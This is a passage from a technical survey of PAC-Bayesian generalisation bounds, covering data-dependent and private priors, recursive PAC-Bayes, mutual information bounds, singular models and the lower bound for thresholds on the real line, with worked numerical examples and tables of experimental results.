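| 10 | 100,000 | 57.6 | 0.215 | 10.4 | 0.212 |

With one parameter, there is little divergence to remove, so halving the sample hurts more than the learned prior helps. Splitting the sample helps slightly when there are ten parameters.

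The average posterior is the best prior among those that do not depend on the sample, so one might expect it to beat any split. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, showed that it does not always. Let K₀ be the average divergence from the average posterior, and K₁ the average divergence from the best prior that may depend on m of the examples. For the linear form of the basic bound and a randomly chosen set of m examples, the split gives the smaller bound on average when

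[K₁ + log(1/ε)]/(N − m) < [K₀ + log(1/ε)]/N.

Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a case in which letting the prior depend on part of the sample greatly improves the bound. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples, one at a time, and most of the input dimensions are pure noise. The t-th example moves the weights by a step proportional to 1/t, so the noise in the first few examples dominates the final weights. The first 24 examples account for about 98% of the variance of the noise in those weights. Because a prior that does not depend on the sample cannot reflect this noise, even the best such prior gives a bound above 1. If the prior may use the first 24 examples, the bound on the other 76 is about 0.15.

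Training a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, has a similar property. Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on all the data and centred a Gaussian posterior on the final weights. They centred the prior on the weights from a second run on only the first part of the data, in the same order. Their best bound on MNIST was about 0.11, compared with 0.46 for the best previously published bound. In all three combinations of network and data set they tested, the best bound used some data for the prior. The bounds became looser when they trained the network to a lower error, apparently because longer training makes the final weights harder to predict.

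In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, the prior is a Gaussian centred either on random weights or on weights learned from half of the 60,000 MNIST training images. The posterior starts at the prior, and training minimises a PAC-Bayesian bound. For a four-layer network, the certified error was 0.217 with the random prior and 0.016 with the learned one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 15-layer network with 13 million parameters had a certified error of 0.195 when the prior was learned from half of the 50,000 training images, and 0.167 when it was learned from 70%.

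Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, compared several splits on six data sets and concluded that the best share of data for learning the prior may depend on the data set. They also got promising results by setting aside a small percentage of the prior's data to validate the prior.

A learner can also use each part of the data for both training and evaluation. In the cross-bounding method of Zantedeschi and colleagues (2021), the learner trains a set of base classifiers on each part and evaluates the resulting posterior on the other part. The theorem then bounds the risk of any weighted average of the two posteriors. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) applies this method to majority votes, and *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) extends the idea to a single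 vote drawn at random from the posterior.

When the weights are discrete, the posterior can even be a single predictor. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) treats networks whose n weights each take one of two values. The learner trains reference weights on the first part of the data, and the prior flips each of them independently with probability p < 1/2. If the final network differs from the reference in k weights, its divergence is

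k log(1/p) + (n − k) log(1/(1 − p)).

With n = 1,000, k = 10 and p = 0.01, this is 56. A uniform prior over all settings of the weights would give 1,000 log 2 ≈ 693.

### The held-out-test objection

If the posterior stays close to the prior, a split-sample bound does little more than an ordinary held-out test, since both use one part of the data for training and another for measuring the error. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) left data-dependent priors out of their study, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, for this reason, arguing that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 the method is equivalent to a train–test split with added complexity. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, object that such a bound does not analyse how the learner obtained the prior, and so cannot explain why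 the prior does not overfit.

The results in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* support the objection. The last column of the table adds an ordinary held-out bound for the single network at the centre of the prior. This bound comes from Seeger's inequality with ε = 0.025 and log(1/ε) as the only term in the numerator. It is calculated on the assumption that the network's error on the held-out images equals its test error.

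| Data and network | Share for prior | Certified error | Test error of posterior | Test error of prior's centre | Held-out bound for prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 50% | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.373 | 0.231 | 0.252 | 0.259 |

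In the first three rows, the posterior is hardly better than the prior, and the held-out bound is smaller than the certified error. In the last row, the training objective allowed the posterior to move further from the prior. The posterior's test error fell by two percentage points, but the larger divergence raised the certified error far above the held-out bound.

Dziugaite and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that someone who only wants the tightest bound should use most of any extra data to train a better classifier and keep a small fraction for a simple test. But they wanted to understand why training works, and a held-out test only certifies that it did. Learning a prior from part of the data shows how far that part already determines the final weights. In their experiments, once the prior had been trained on 40% of the data, also training it on a fresh sample in place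 of the remaining data brought it no closer to the final weights.

Another reply is that a held-out test set takes examples away from training, while a PAC-Bayesian posterior can learn from all of them. This should matter most when data are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) examined samples of around 30 points. In a simple controlled setting, PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with the commonly used Chernoff test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees.

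So the objection is largely right when the goal is to certify one large network. A split-sample bound still has the advantage of holding for all posteriors at once, so it can serve as a training objective.

A more recent method uses held-out data without labels. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certify a network without modifying it. They train a simpler surrogate with a tight bound, which may come from PAC-Bayesian theory, and add a bound on how often the two models disagree. Catoni's similar disagreement term required knowing the distribution of the patterns, but Bazinet and colleagues estimate theirs from a small unlabelled sample. They applied the method to image classifiers and to the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2.

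### Private priors learned from the whole sample

A prior may also depend on every example if it depends only weakly on each. Dziugaite and Roy used differential privacy to make this condition precise in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018). A randomised procedure is differentially private with parameter η if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^η. A prior learned by such a procedure should behave almost as if it depended only on the data distribution, as Catoni's Gibbs prior does.

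*Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) gives the resulting bound in full. If π_S denotes the private prior, then with probability at least 1 − ε, for every posterior ρ, the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with parameters ρ(r) and ρ(R) is at most

[K(ρ, π_S) + log(2√N) + 2 max{log(3/ε), Nη²}] / N.

The bound uses all N examples and accounts for the prior's dependence on them through the last term. With N = 60,000 and ε = 0.01, this term adds almost nothing to the right-hand side if η is below 0.01, because log(3/ε) is then the larger of the two quantities. At η = 0.1, the term is 1,200 and adds 0.02. More data does not reduce this contribution unless η also falls.

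Dziugaite and Roy used a Gibbs posterior as their private procedure. On the MNIST network mentioned above, their bound was 0.21 at β = 3,000 and 0.65 at β = 100,000, compared with 0.26 and 1 for the bound of Lever and colleagues. Dziugaite and Roy sampled from the Gibbs posterior only approximately, by adding noise to gradient descent, and Lampert and colleagues point out that the privacy guarantee does not formally cover this approximation. Alquier notes that later work on neural networks split the sample to avoid having to check privacy.

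Lampert and colleagues have since made the method work for a training algorithm that people use. They measure the dependence of the prior on the sample by its approximate max-information κ. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the dependence can raise the probability of an event, after allowing for a small probability of failure. Their bound replaces the last term above with κ and slightly changes the logarithm:

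[K(ρ, π_S) + κ + log(4√N/ε)] / N.

For N = 60,000, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an older result of Dwork and colleagues limits κ to about 342, and the new analysis lowers this bound to about 115. More importantly, Lampert and colleagues also bound κ for weaker definitions of privacy, which differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) satisfies even though it does not satisfy the strict one. DP-SGD limits the influence of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to each update.

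One experiment used DP-SGD to learn the centre of a Gaussian prior from the whole training set. On MNIST, with 1.2 million parameters, the certified error was 0.233, compared with 0.325 for a prior that did not depend on the data. The max-information was 1,224, about four-fifths of the complexity term. The noise in DP-SGD also made the posterior fit less well, with a training error of 0.144 compared with 0.104.

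On CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 0.9, the differences depend on the size of the network:

| Parameters | Prior independent of the data | Prior from DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 9,946 | 0.738 | 0.716 |
| 5.9 million | no information | 0.782 |
| 13.2 million | no information | 0.757 |

García-Pérez and colleagues obtained the value 0.738 in 2025. They called their results the first informative PAC-Bayesian bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10 without data-dependent priors.

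For a network of about 13 million parameters, the split-sample certificate was 0.167, far below the 0.757 from the private prior. The private bound also covers the training of the prior, so it avoids the held-out-test objection, but it certifies a much worse predictor, a posterior with a training error of 0.648. Lampert and colleagues regard their bounds as a way to study how privacy and generalisation interact, and warn practitioners against treating them as a guide.

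### Recursive PAC-Bayes

A split-sample bound depends on the number of examples in the second part of the sample but not on the number used to learn the prior, so it treats a prior learned from 100 examples the same as one learned from 30,000. Seldin compares this to a leak in a pipeline, because a learner who updates the prior several times loses the earlier information at each step.

Mhammedi and colleagues (2019) had already combined data splitting with a relative bound. They learned both a prior and a reference predictor from the first part of the data. They then used only the second part to bound the posterior's excess risk over the reference and, separately, the reference's own risk. The bound on the reference's risk needs no divergence term because the reference does not depend on the second part.

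Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, use the previous posterior as the reference and scale its risk by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If π is the distribution learned from the first part, then

ρ(R) = [ρ(R) − γπ(R)] + γπ(R).

The distribution π does not depend on the second part, so it is a valid prior for bounding the bracket on that part. It is also a posterior relative to an earlier, flat prior, so Seeger's inequality bounds π(R) using all N examples, including those from which the learner built π. If the first part is itself split, the same decomposition applies to π(R), and so on down to the flat prior.

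With γ = 1/2, the bracket equals

½ρ(R) + ½[ρ(R) − π(R)].

Half of it is an ordinary error rate, and the other half is a difference between two predictors, in which their shared noise cancels. At γ = 1, only the difference would remain, but the entire previous bound would carry over, so the bound would fall only if the new posterior provably had a lower risk than the old one. At γ = 1/2, only half of the previous bound carries over at each stage.

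The loss difference for one example takes the values −γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1, depending on which of the two predictors errs. Because Seeger's inequality works poorly for such differences, Wu and colleagues write them as weighted sums of binary variables and apply the inequality to each variable.

The experiments tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing images are the same size as MNIST's. Each dataset has 60,000 training images, and the two split-sample methods used half of them for the prior.

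| Method | MNIST bound | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.457 | 0.335 | 0.464 | 0.384 |
| Split sample | 0.408 | 0.371 | 0.440 | 0.413 |
| Split sample with excess risk | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.342 | 0.285 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.321 | 0.139 | 0.404 | 0.266 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.203 | 0.109 | 0.293 | 0.213 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.158 | 0.097 | 0.242 | 0.192 |

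With two stages, the recursive bound is looser than that of Mhammedi and colleagues because it includes half of a poor first bound. More stages remove this problem. In the eight-stage run on MNIST, the first posterior used 469 images and had a bound of 0.612, which enters the final bound with a weight of 1/128. In the last stage, the bound on the bracket was 0.074, and half of the previous bound, 0.166, added another 0.083. The divergence between successive distributions fell from about 1,850 at the second stage to about 18 at the eighth, so later posteriors were better priors for the stages that followed them.

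These bounds are well above the best split-sample certificate on MNIST. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* had reported 0.028 for a small fully connected network whose prior was already accurate after ordinary training on half the images. The split-sample baseline of Wu and colleagues had a test error of 0.371, so their comparison measures how much recursion improves one particular training procedure. They fixed γ at 1/2 and always kept half of the images for the last stage, and suggest that tuning either could tighten the bound.

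## Localisation for other losses, mutual information bounds and hard classes

Catoni derived his local and relative bounds for the 0–1 error in models of finite dimension. Both ideas extend to other losses and to some models with infinitely many parameters. But in the worst case they fail even for thresholds on the real line, unless the prior is allowed to depend on the sample in a limited way.

### Mutual information bounds

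Catoni's Gibbs prior approximates the average posterior ρ̄. The learner cannot compute ρ̄, but a theorem can still use it as the prior. On average over samples, Alquier's version of the basic bound is

E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r)] + λ/(8N) + E[K(ρ, π)]/λ.

With π = ρ̄, the average divergence becomes the mutual information I between the sample and the chosen parameter. The best λ is then √(8NI), and

E[ρ(R)] − E[ρ(r)] ≤ √(I/(2N)).

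In the earlier example with cubes and N = 1000, the mutual information I was 6.9 and the divergence from the flat prior was 34.5. The upper bound on the average gap is therefore 0.059 with the average posterior as prior and 0.131 with the flat prior.

Russo and Zou introduced mutual information bounds in 2016, and Xu and Raginsky developed them in 2017. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) point out in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* that Catoni had already identified, in his monograph, the prior that turns the average divergence into the mutual information. Alquier writes that the community missed Catoni's localisation technique and later rediscovered it as mutual information bounds.

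A short calculation for Gibbs posteriors supports him. The logarithm of the density of ρ with respect to ρ̄ is −λr(θ), plus one term that depends only on θ and another that depends only on the sample. We can average this logarithm under ρ, subtract its average under ρ̄, and then average over samples. The two extra terms cancel, which leaves

E[K(ρ, ρ̄)] + E[K(ρ̄, ρ)] = λ{E[ρ(R)] − E[ρ(r)]}.

Alquier credits this exact formula to Aminian and colleagues. Its first term is the mutual information I, so I is at most λ times the gap. Substituting this into the bound above gives an average gap of at most λ/(2N) for any model. With N = 1000, λ = 100 and an average empirical risk of 0.3, the average risk is at most 0.35. Catoni's local bound for the same Gibbs posterior was 0.375, and it did not depend on the size of the model either.

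The mutual information bound holds only on average because I is an average over samples. The learner could use ρ̄ as the prior in a deviation bound for a particular sample, but the complexity term would then be that sample's K(ρ, ρ̄), which may be far larger than I. Suppose that this divergence is 1 on 99% of samples and 600 on the rest. The mutual information is then about 7, so the average gap is at most 0.059 for N = 1000. On the other 1% of samples, a divergence of 600 would allow a gap of more than 0.5.

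The learner also cannot compute I, so applying the bound requires an upper limit on it. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, call a related information term intractable for practical optimisers and describe work that replaces it with assumptions about how much the output changes when some training examples change. The basic mutual information bound lacks Catoni's second step, which replaces the unknown divergence with one measured on the sample. Alquier's word "rediscovered" is therefore accurate for the choice of prior but not for the computable bound.

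### The Bernstein condition

Relative bounds depend on the variance of a difference in loss. For the 0–1 error, this difference takes only three values, which Catoni's exact formulas exploit. For a general loss between 0 and 1, write ℓ(θ) for the loss of predictor θ on a new example and R(θ) for its average. The Bernstein condition requires a constant B such that, for every θ,

E[(ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*))²] ≤ B [R(θ) − R(θ*)].

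The variance of the loss difference is then at most B times the excess risk. For the 0–1 error, the left-hand side of the condition is the probability that exactly one of the two predictors errs, so the margin assumption with κ = 1 implies the condition with B = 1/c. For κ > 1, the corresponding condition raises the excess risk on the right-hand side to the power 1/κ.

Alquier's proof of a fast rate replaces Catoni's exact formula with Bernstein's inequality. For a fixed θ and λ ≤ N, with R′ and r′ again the true and empirical excess risk,

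E[exp{λ(R′ − r′)}] ≤ exp{(λ²/N) × variance} ≤ exp{Bλ²R′/N}.

If λ is at most N/(2B), the exponent on the right is at most half of λR′, so subtracting it from the left still leaves at least half of the excess risk. Averaging over the prior and taking the supremum over posteriors, as in the basic bound, gives Alquier's Theorem 4.3. For the Gibbs posterior ρ at λ = N/max(2B, 1),

E[ρ(R)] − R_min ≤ 2 inf over ρ′ of { ρ′(R) − R_min + K(ρ′, π)/λ }.

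In a model of dimension d, the right-hand side is at most 2(d/λ) log(eλ/d). Alquier's localised version, Theorem 4.8, uses the Gibbs prior at inverse temperature λ/4 and gives 12d/λ, without the logarithm.

For d = 10 and B = 2, which corresponds to the earlier margin example with c = 0.5, the localised bound is 0.0048 at N = 100,000 and the flat bound is 0.0071. At N = 1000 the localised bound is larger, at 0.48 compared with 0.34. The two bounds cross near N = 6,000. Catoni's relative bound was 0.0011 at N = 100,000, so the more general proof gives a bound about four times larger. Alquier warns that he does not aim for the best constants.

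Some losses satisfy the condition because they are curved. Take the squared loss, with responses and predictions in an interval of length 1, and suppose that the model contains every weighted average of two of its predictors. Moving from the best predictor f* a fraction t of the way towards another predictor f changes the risk by

ta + t²E[(f − f*)²],

where a cannot be negative, since otherwise a small step would improve on f*. At t = 1, this shows that the excess risk of f is at least E[(f − f*)²]. The difference in loss is at most 2|f − f*|, so the condition holds with B = 4, the constant that Grünwald and colleagues give. No assumption about label noise is necessary.

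The condition can fail when the model does not contain the averages of its predictors. Suppose the response is −1/2 or 1/2 with equal probability, and the model contains only the constant predictions −1/4 and 1/4. Both predictions have the same risk, but their losses always differ by 1/2, so no B satisfies the condition.

Many classification methods minimise the logistic loss, a smooth convex substitute for the 0–1 error. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a Bernstein-type condition for this loss near the best predictor, assuming bounded outputs and label probabilities between τ and 1 − τ. They call the second assumption a margin condition, but it excludes labels that are almost certain. Mammen and Tsybakov's margin condition instead restricts labels that are almost coin flips. The constant in Wang and Yang's condition is 8/(τ(1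 − τ)), or about 89 for τ = 0.1. The resulting bound applies to the excess logistic loss, so a guarantee on the error rate would require another inequality relating the two.

### Unbounded losses

These proofs use the assumption that losses are bounded only in the exponential inequality for a single predictor. The same derivations therefore work, with a different constant, for unbounded losses with tails as light as a Gaussian's. Alquier refers readers to work by Grünwald and Mehta for conditions that give fast rates with more general unbounded losses.

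Heavier tails can change the divergence as well. If each loss has variance at most v, a bound that Alquier proved with Guedj states that, with probability at least 1 − ε, all posteriors satisfy

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + √( v [1 + χ²(ρ, π)] / (Nε) ).

Here 1 + χ² is the average under the prior of the squared density of ρ with respect to π. The location and width of the prior matter far more in this bound than in bounds that use the KL divergence. In the example with cubes, 1 + χ² is the ratio of the volumes, which is 10¹⁵ for the flat prior and 1,024 for the prior cube of twice the side, while the KL divergences were 34.5 and 6.9. Even with the narrower prior, the last term is about 10 for v = 1, N = 1000 and ε = 0.01, partly because ε appears without a logarithm. Alquier also describes methods that keep the KL divergence and instead truncate the loss or make it less sensitive to large values.

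### Aggregation and Gaussian process regression

Aggregation combines a family of base predictors into one that predicts nearly as well as the best of them. With M base predictors and equal prior weights, the classical complexity term is log M. In *Local Risk Bounds for Statistical Aggregation*, Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2023) replace the global complexity in such results with a smaller local one. Some of their proofs use Catoni's localisation. They study exponential weights, which average the base predictors under a Gibbs distribution, and Q-aggregation, for which they obtain deviation bounds of the best possible order. Their results improve earlier bounds for both fixed and random inputs.

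Alquier's localised theorem shows how much such a replacement can tighten a bound, although it concerns a randomly drawn predictor instead of an average. In the earlier example with a million predictors, ten shared the lowest risk and the rest had a risk 0.1 higher. If the ten never err, the Bernstein condition holds with B = 1. With N = 1000 and λ = 500, localisation then reduces the complexity term from 13.8 to 2.6. The bound on the excess risk falls proportionally less, from 0.055 to 0.021, because the localised theorem has a larger constant.

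Regression with Gaussian processes tests localisation in models with infinitely many parameters. In *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression*, Flynn considers noisy measurements of an unknown function f* at N fixed inputs. The prior is a random function whose values at the inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by an N × N kernel matrix. If s₁, …, s_N are the eigenvalues of this matrix, the usual complexity term is the information gain

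G(η) = ½ Σ log(1 + ηsᵢ).

The information gain equals the mutual information between f* and the measurements when f* is drawn from the prior and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1/η. The effective dimension, D(η) = Σ ηsᵢ/(1 + ηsᵢ), instead counts the directions with eigenvalues well above 1/η. It often gives better rates, because the information gain can grow faster by a factor of log N.

Flynn connects the two by differentiating G, which gives D(η) = 2ηG′(η). Integrating this,

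G(η) = ∫ from 0 to η of D(t)/(2t) dt.

The flat complexity term in Catoni's theory is also an integral over inverse temperatures starting at zero, and localisation removes the first part of it. Flynn uses Catoni's technique with a Gaussian process prior concentrated around f*. The information gain then becomes the relative information gain G(η) − G(β), which is the integral from β to η. Because D increases with t, this integral is at most ½D(η) log(η/β).

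Suppose that ten eigenvalues equal N and the others are negligible, and take η = 1 and β = 1/8. For N = 1000, the information gain is 34.5 and the relative information gain is 10.4. For N = 100,000, the information gain is 57.6 and the relative information gain is still 10.4.

The full bound, like Catoni's local deviation bound, contains 2 log(1/ε). Let α be the scale of the prior, ‖f*‖ the norm of f* in the function space of the kernel, and σ a constant that limits the tails of the noise. With probability at least 1 − ε, the average squared distance from f* at the inputs is at most

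{ 2[G(2ηα) − G(2βα)] + ‖f*‖²/(2α) + 2 log(1/ε) } / { N(η − β − 2σ²η² − 2σ²β²) }.

The bound also applies to kernel ridge regression, which returns a single function, because that function is the mean of the Gaussian process posterior.

If the eigenvalues of the kernel itself decay as i^(−p) with p > 1, the bound gives the minimax rate N^(−p/(1+p)), which is N^(−2/3) for p = 2. Using the information gain would add a power of log N to the rate. The effective dimension grows with N here, so localisation doesn't require a bounded complexity term. The learner must set α using p to reach this rate, and f* must belong to the kernel's function space.

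### Singular models

In many models, different parameter values give the same predictor. A flat prior then puts more mass near the best predictor than one would expect from the number of parameters, so counting parameters overstates the complexity term for that prior.

A model has two parameters, a and b, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If the excess risk is a² + b², the parameters with excess risk below 0.0001 form a quarter disc with a prior mass of 0.00008. If the model only uses the product ab and the excess risk is (ab)², every point on the two axes is optimal, and the region with excess risk below 0.0001 has a prior mass of 0.056. The smallest possible KL divergence from the prior for a posterior confined to this region is 9.5 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

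Wang and Yang use a measure of this volume from Watanabe's singular learning theory, the real log canonical threshold. If the prior mass of parameters with excess risk below t shrinks as t^D, possibly multiplied by a power of log(1/t), the threshold is D. Formally, −D is the largest pole of the function

ζ(s) = ∫ (excess risk)^s dπ.

For instance, when the mass is exactly t^D for t between 0 and 1, ζ(s) = D/(s + D). Around a single smooth minimum, D is half the number of parameters, like Catoni's dimension. D is 1 for a² + b² and 1/2 for (ab)².

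Their theorem applies a relative bound to the Gibbs posterior. It requires a Bernstein-type condition with a constant L that also allows some unbounded losses. At inverse temperature N/L, if the condition permits it, the posterior's excess risk is at most

(4L/N) × [D log N − (m − 1) log log N + log(2/ε) + C]

with probability at least 1 − ε. Here m is the order of the pole, and C does not depend on N.

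One application is matrix completion, in which the learner estimates a matrix from noisy observations of some of its entries. The learner writes a d₁ × d₂ matrix as the product of a d₁ × H and an H × d₂ matrix, where H is larger than the true rank. The threshold depends on the shape of the matrix:

| Matrix | True rank | H | Half the number of parameters | Threshold D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 10 | 1 | 5 | 2,525 | 522.5 |
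| 100 × 100 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 582 |

The saving is greatest for long, narrow matrices, such as ratings of a few items by many users. But C is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. For the first matrix, H²(d₁ + d₂) is 25,250, whereas D log N is 4,800 at N = 10,000 observations, as many as the matrix has entries. Unless the hidden constants are small, C dominates the bound at such sample sizes.

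For neural networks with ReLU units, D is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, D is at most 30.5, even if the learner trains a network with 100 hidden units, where half the number of parameters is 600.5. With squared loss, predictions between −1 and 1, σ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and N = 100,000, if C were zero, the bound would be 0.47 using 30.5 for D and 9.1 using 600.5. The largest possible excess risk is 4. The result assumes that some ReLU network of limited size computes the true function exactly, and C may depend on the larger trained network.

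These bounds are relative but not local, and they contain a factor of log N that localisation could remove. For the product ab, Catoni's dimension is also 1/2, and the squared loss satisfies the Bernstein condition when the model contains the true function. If the loss is also bounded, Alquier's localised theorem then gives an excess risk of order 1/N.

### Thresholds on the real line

*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) showed that PAC-Bayesian bounds can fail on the easy problem of learning a threshold on the real line from examples labelled without noise. Wherever the threshold lies, a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε) divided by the target error is enough to learn it. Yet for every learning algorithm, there is a distribution of examples on which either the divergence is arbitrarily large or the error rate exceeds 1/4.

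The result also covers priors that depend on the data distribution, so neither the Gibbs prior nor the average posterior avoids it. Even for the best prior, the KL divergence between posterior and prior can be large. Suppose, for example, that there are n possible patterns, 1/1000, 1/1000², 1/1000³ and so on, all equally likely and all labelled "yes". A learner sees N of them and draws a threshold uniformly between zero and the smallest pattern in the sample. Its average error rate is only about 1/N. But 99.9% of the posterior's mass lies between the smallest pattern in the sample and the next smaller possible pattern. Posteriors with different smallest patterns therefore hardly overlap, and the smallest pattern in the sample can be inferred from the threshold.

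The mutual information is about 1 + log(n/N). For N = 1000, it is 7.9 when there are n = 10⁶ possible patterns and 21.7 when there are 10¹². It grows without limit as n increases, while the error rate stays near 0.001. A learner designed for these patterns could instead spread its thresholds over several orders of magnitude, but Livni and Moran's theorem implies that it would then fail on some other distribution.

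Catoni's local bounds remain valid in such cases but are no longer useful. If almost all of the flat prior's mass lies on bad thresholds, a Gibbs posterior at moderate inverse temperature keeps most of its mass there, so its empirical risk is high. At a much larger inverse temperature, the bound's constants grow too large.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the failure to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who must predict labels one at a time. If it is infinite, the class contains arbitrarily large finite sets of thresholds, so Livni and Moran's theorem applies.

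Ordinary threshold problems are much easier. Catoni uses them to show how to compute his bounds. His example has h measurements, a threshold for each, and a table that assigns a label to every combination of outcomes. With a uniform prior, h = 3, a gap of 0.1 around each threshold and eight combinations present in the sample, the complexity term is 3 log 10 + 8 log 2 ≈ 12.5.

The worst case also requires an extremely fine domain. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) noted that the lower bound grows only slowly with the domain's size. For thresholds stored as 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all possible values keeps the divergence to at most 64 log 2 ≈ 44.4. With N = 1000, ε = 0.01 and no errors on the sample, Catoni's basic bound is then 0.048. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, reviewers objected that Livni and Moran had not considered the tightest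 bounds, and they replied that Seeger's bound can also fail. A sharper function of the same divergence would not help, because the divergence itself can be arbitrarily large.

### Priors that depend on an extra sample

Grünwald and colleagues avoid the failure by letting the prior depend on the training data in a restricted way. They pair each of the N training examples with an example from an imagined second sample, called a ghost sample. The prior may depend on all N pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the training example. Audibert and Catoni had already used such priors, which Audibert called almost exchangeable.

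The proof uses the symmetry of the pairs. Given the pairs, we can decide by independent coin flips which member of each belongs to the training sample. For a fixed predictor, the difference between its error rates on the ghost and training samples is then a sum of N independent terms, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If r_g is the error rate on the ghost sample,

E[exp{λ(r_g(θ) − r(θ))}] ≤ exp(λ²/(2N)).

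The prior is fixed once the pairs are known, so averaging over it and taking the supremum over posteriors works as before. The posterior does not depend on the ghost sample, so the average of ρ(r_g) equals the average of ρ(R). The best λ gives

E[ρ(R)] − E[ρ(r)] ≤ √(2E[K(ρ, π)]/N),

where π now depends on the pairs. With the best such prior, the average divergence is the conditional mutual information, a measure that Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020. It is always finite, because the only unknown information is the outcome of N coin flips.

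For thresholds, the learner can return the largest pattern labelled "no" in the sample, or zero if there is none. The pairs determine at most 2N + 1 possible results. A uniform prior over these values gives a divergence of at most log(2N + 1), or 7.6 for N = 1000, for every distribution. The learner can therefore return a single predictor, which would have infinite divergence from an ordinary continuous prior. More generally, Grünwald and colleagues bound the divergence by h log(2N) for a class of Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension h, if the learner uses a suitable method of minimising the empirical risk.

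Under the Bernstein condition, their main theorem also gives a complexity term equal to the average divergence divided by N, raised to the power κ/(2κ − 1), as in Catoni's relative bounds. The rate is fast when κ = 1. For thresholds without label noise, the fast bound with the published constants is 0.55 at N = 1000, compared with 0.12 for the square-root bound above. At N = 100,000, the two bounds are 0.008 and 0.016 respectively.

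These fast rates apply to the average gap between the true and empirical risk. With high probability, the gap still fluctuates by about 1/√N, even for a single fixed predictor, but this fluctuation no longer multiplies the complexity term. The key lemma holds only for bounded losses. In classification, the learner usually does not know κ, so it cannot evaluate the fast bound.

The conditional prior reintroduces a logarithm because it spreads its mass evenly over all the values that the pairs allow. For thresholds, localising the prior removes this logarithm. The localised prior depends on the true threshold as well as on the pairs, and gives mass 1/2 to the nearest pattern at or below the true threshold, 1/4 to the next, and so on. The nearest pattern belongs to the training sample with probability 1/2, so the learner usually returns one of the first few. The divergence is on average at most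 2 log 2 ≈ 1.4, for any sample size and any distribution without ties between patterns.
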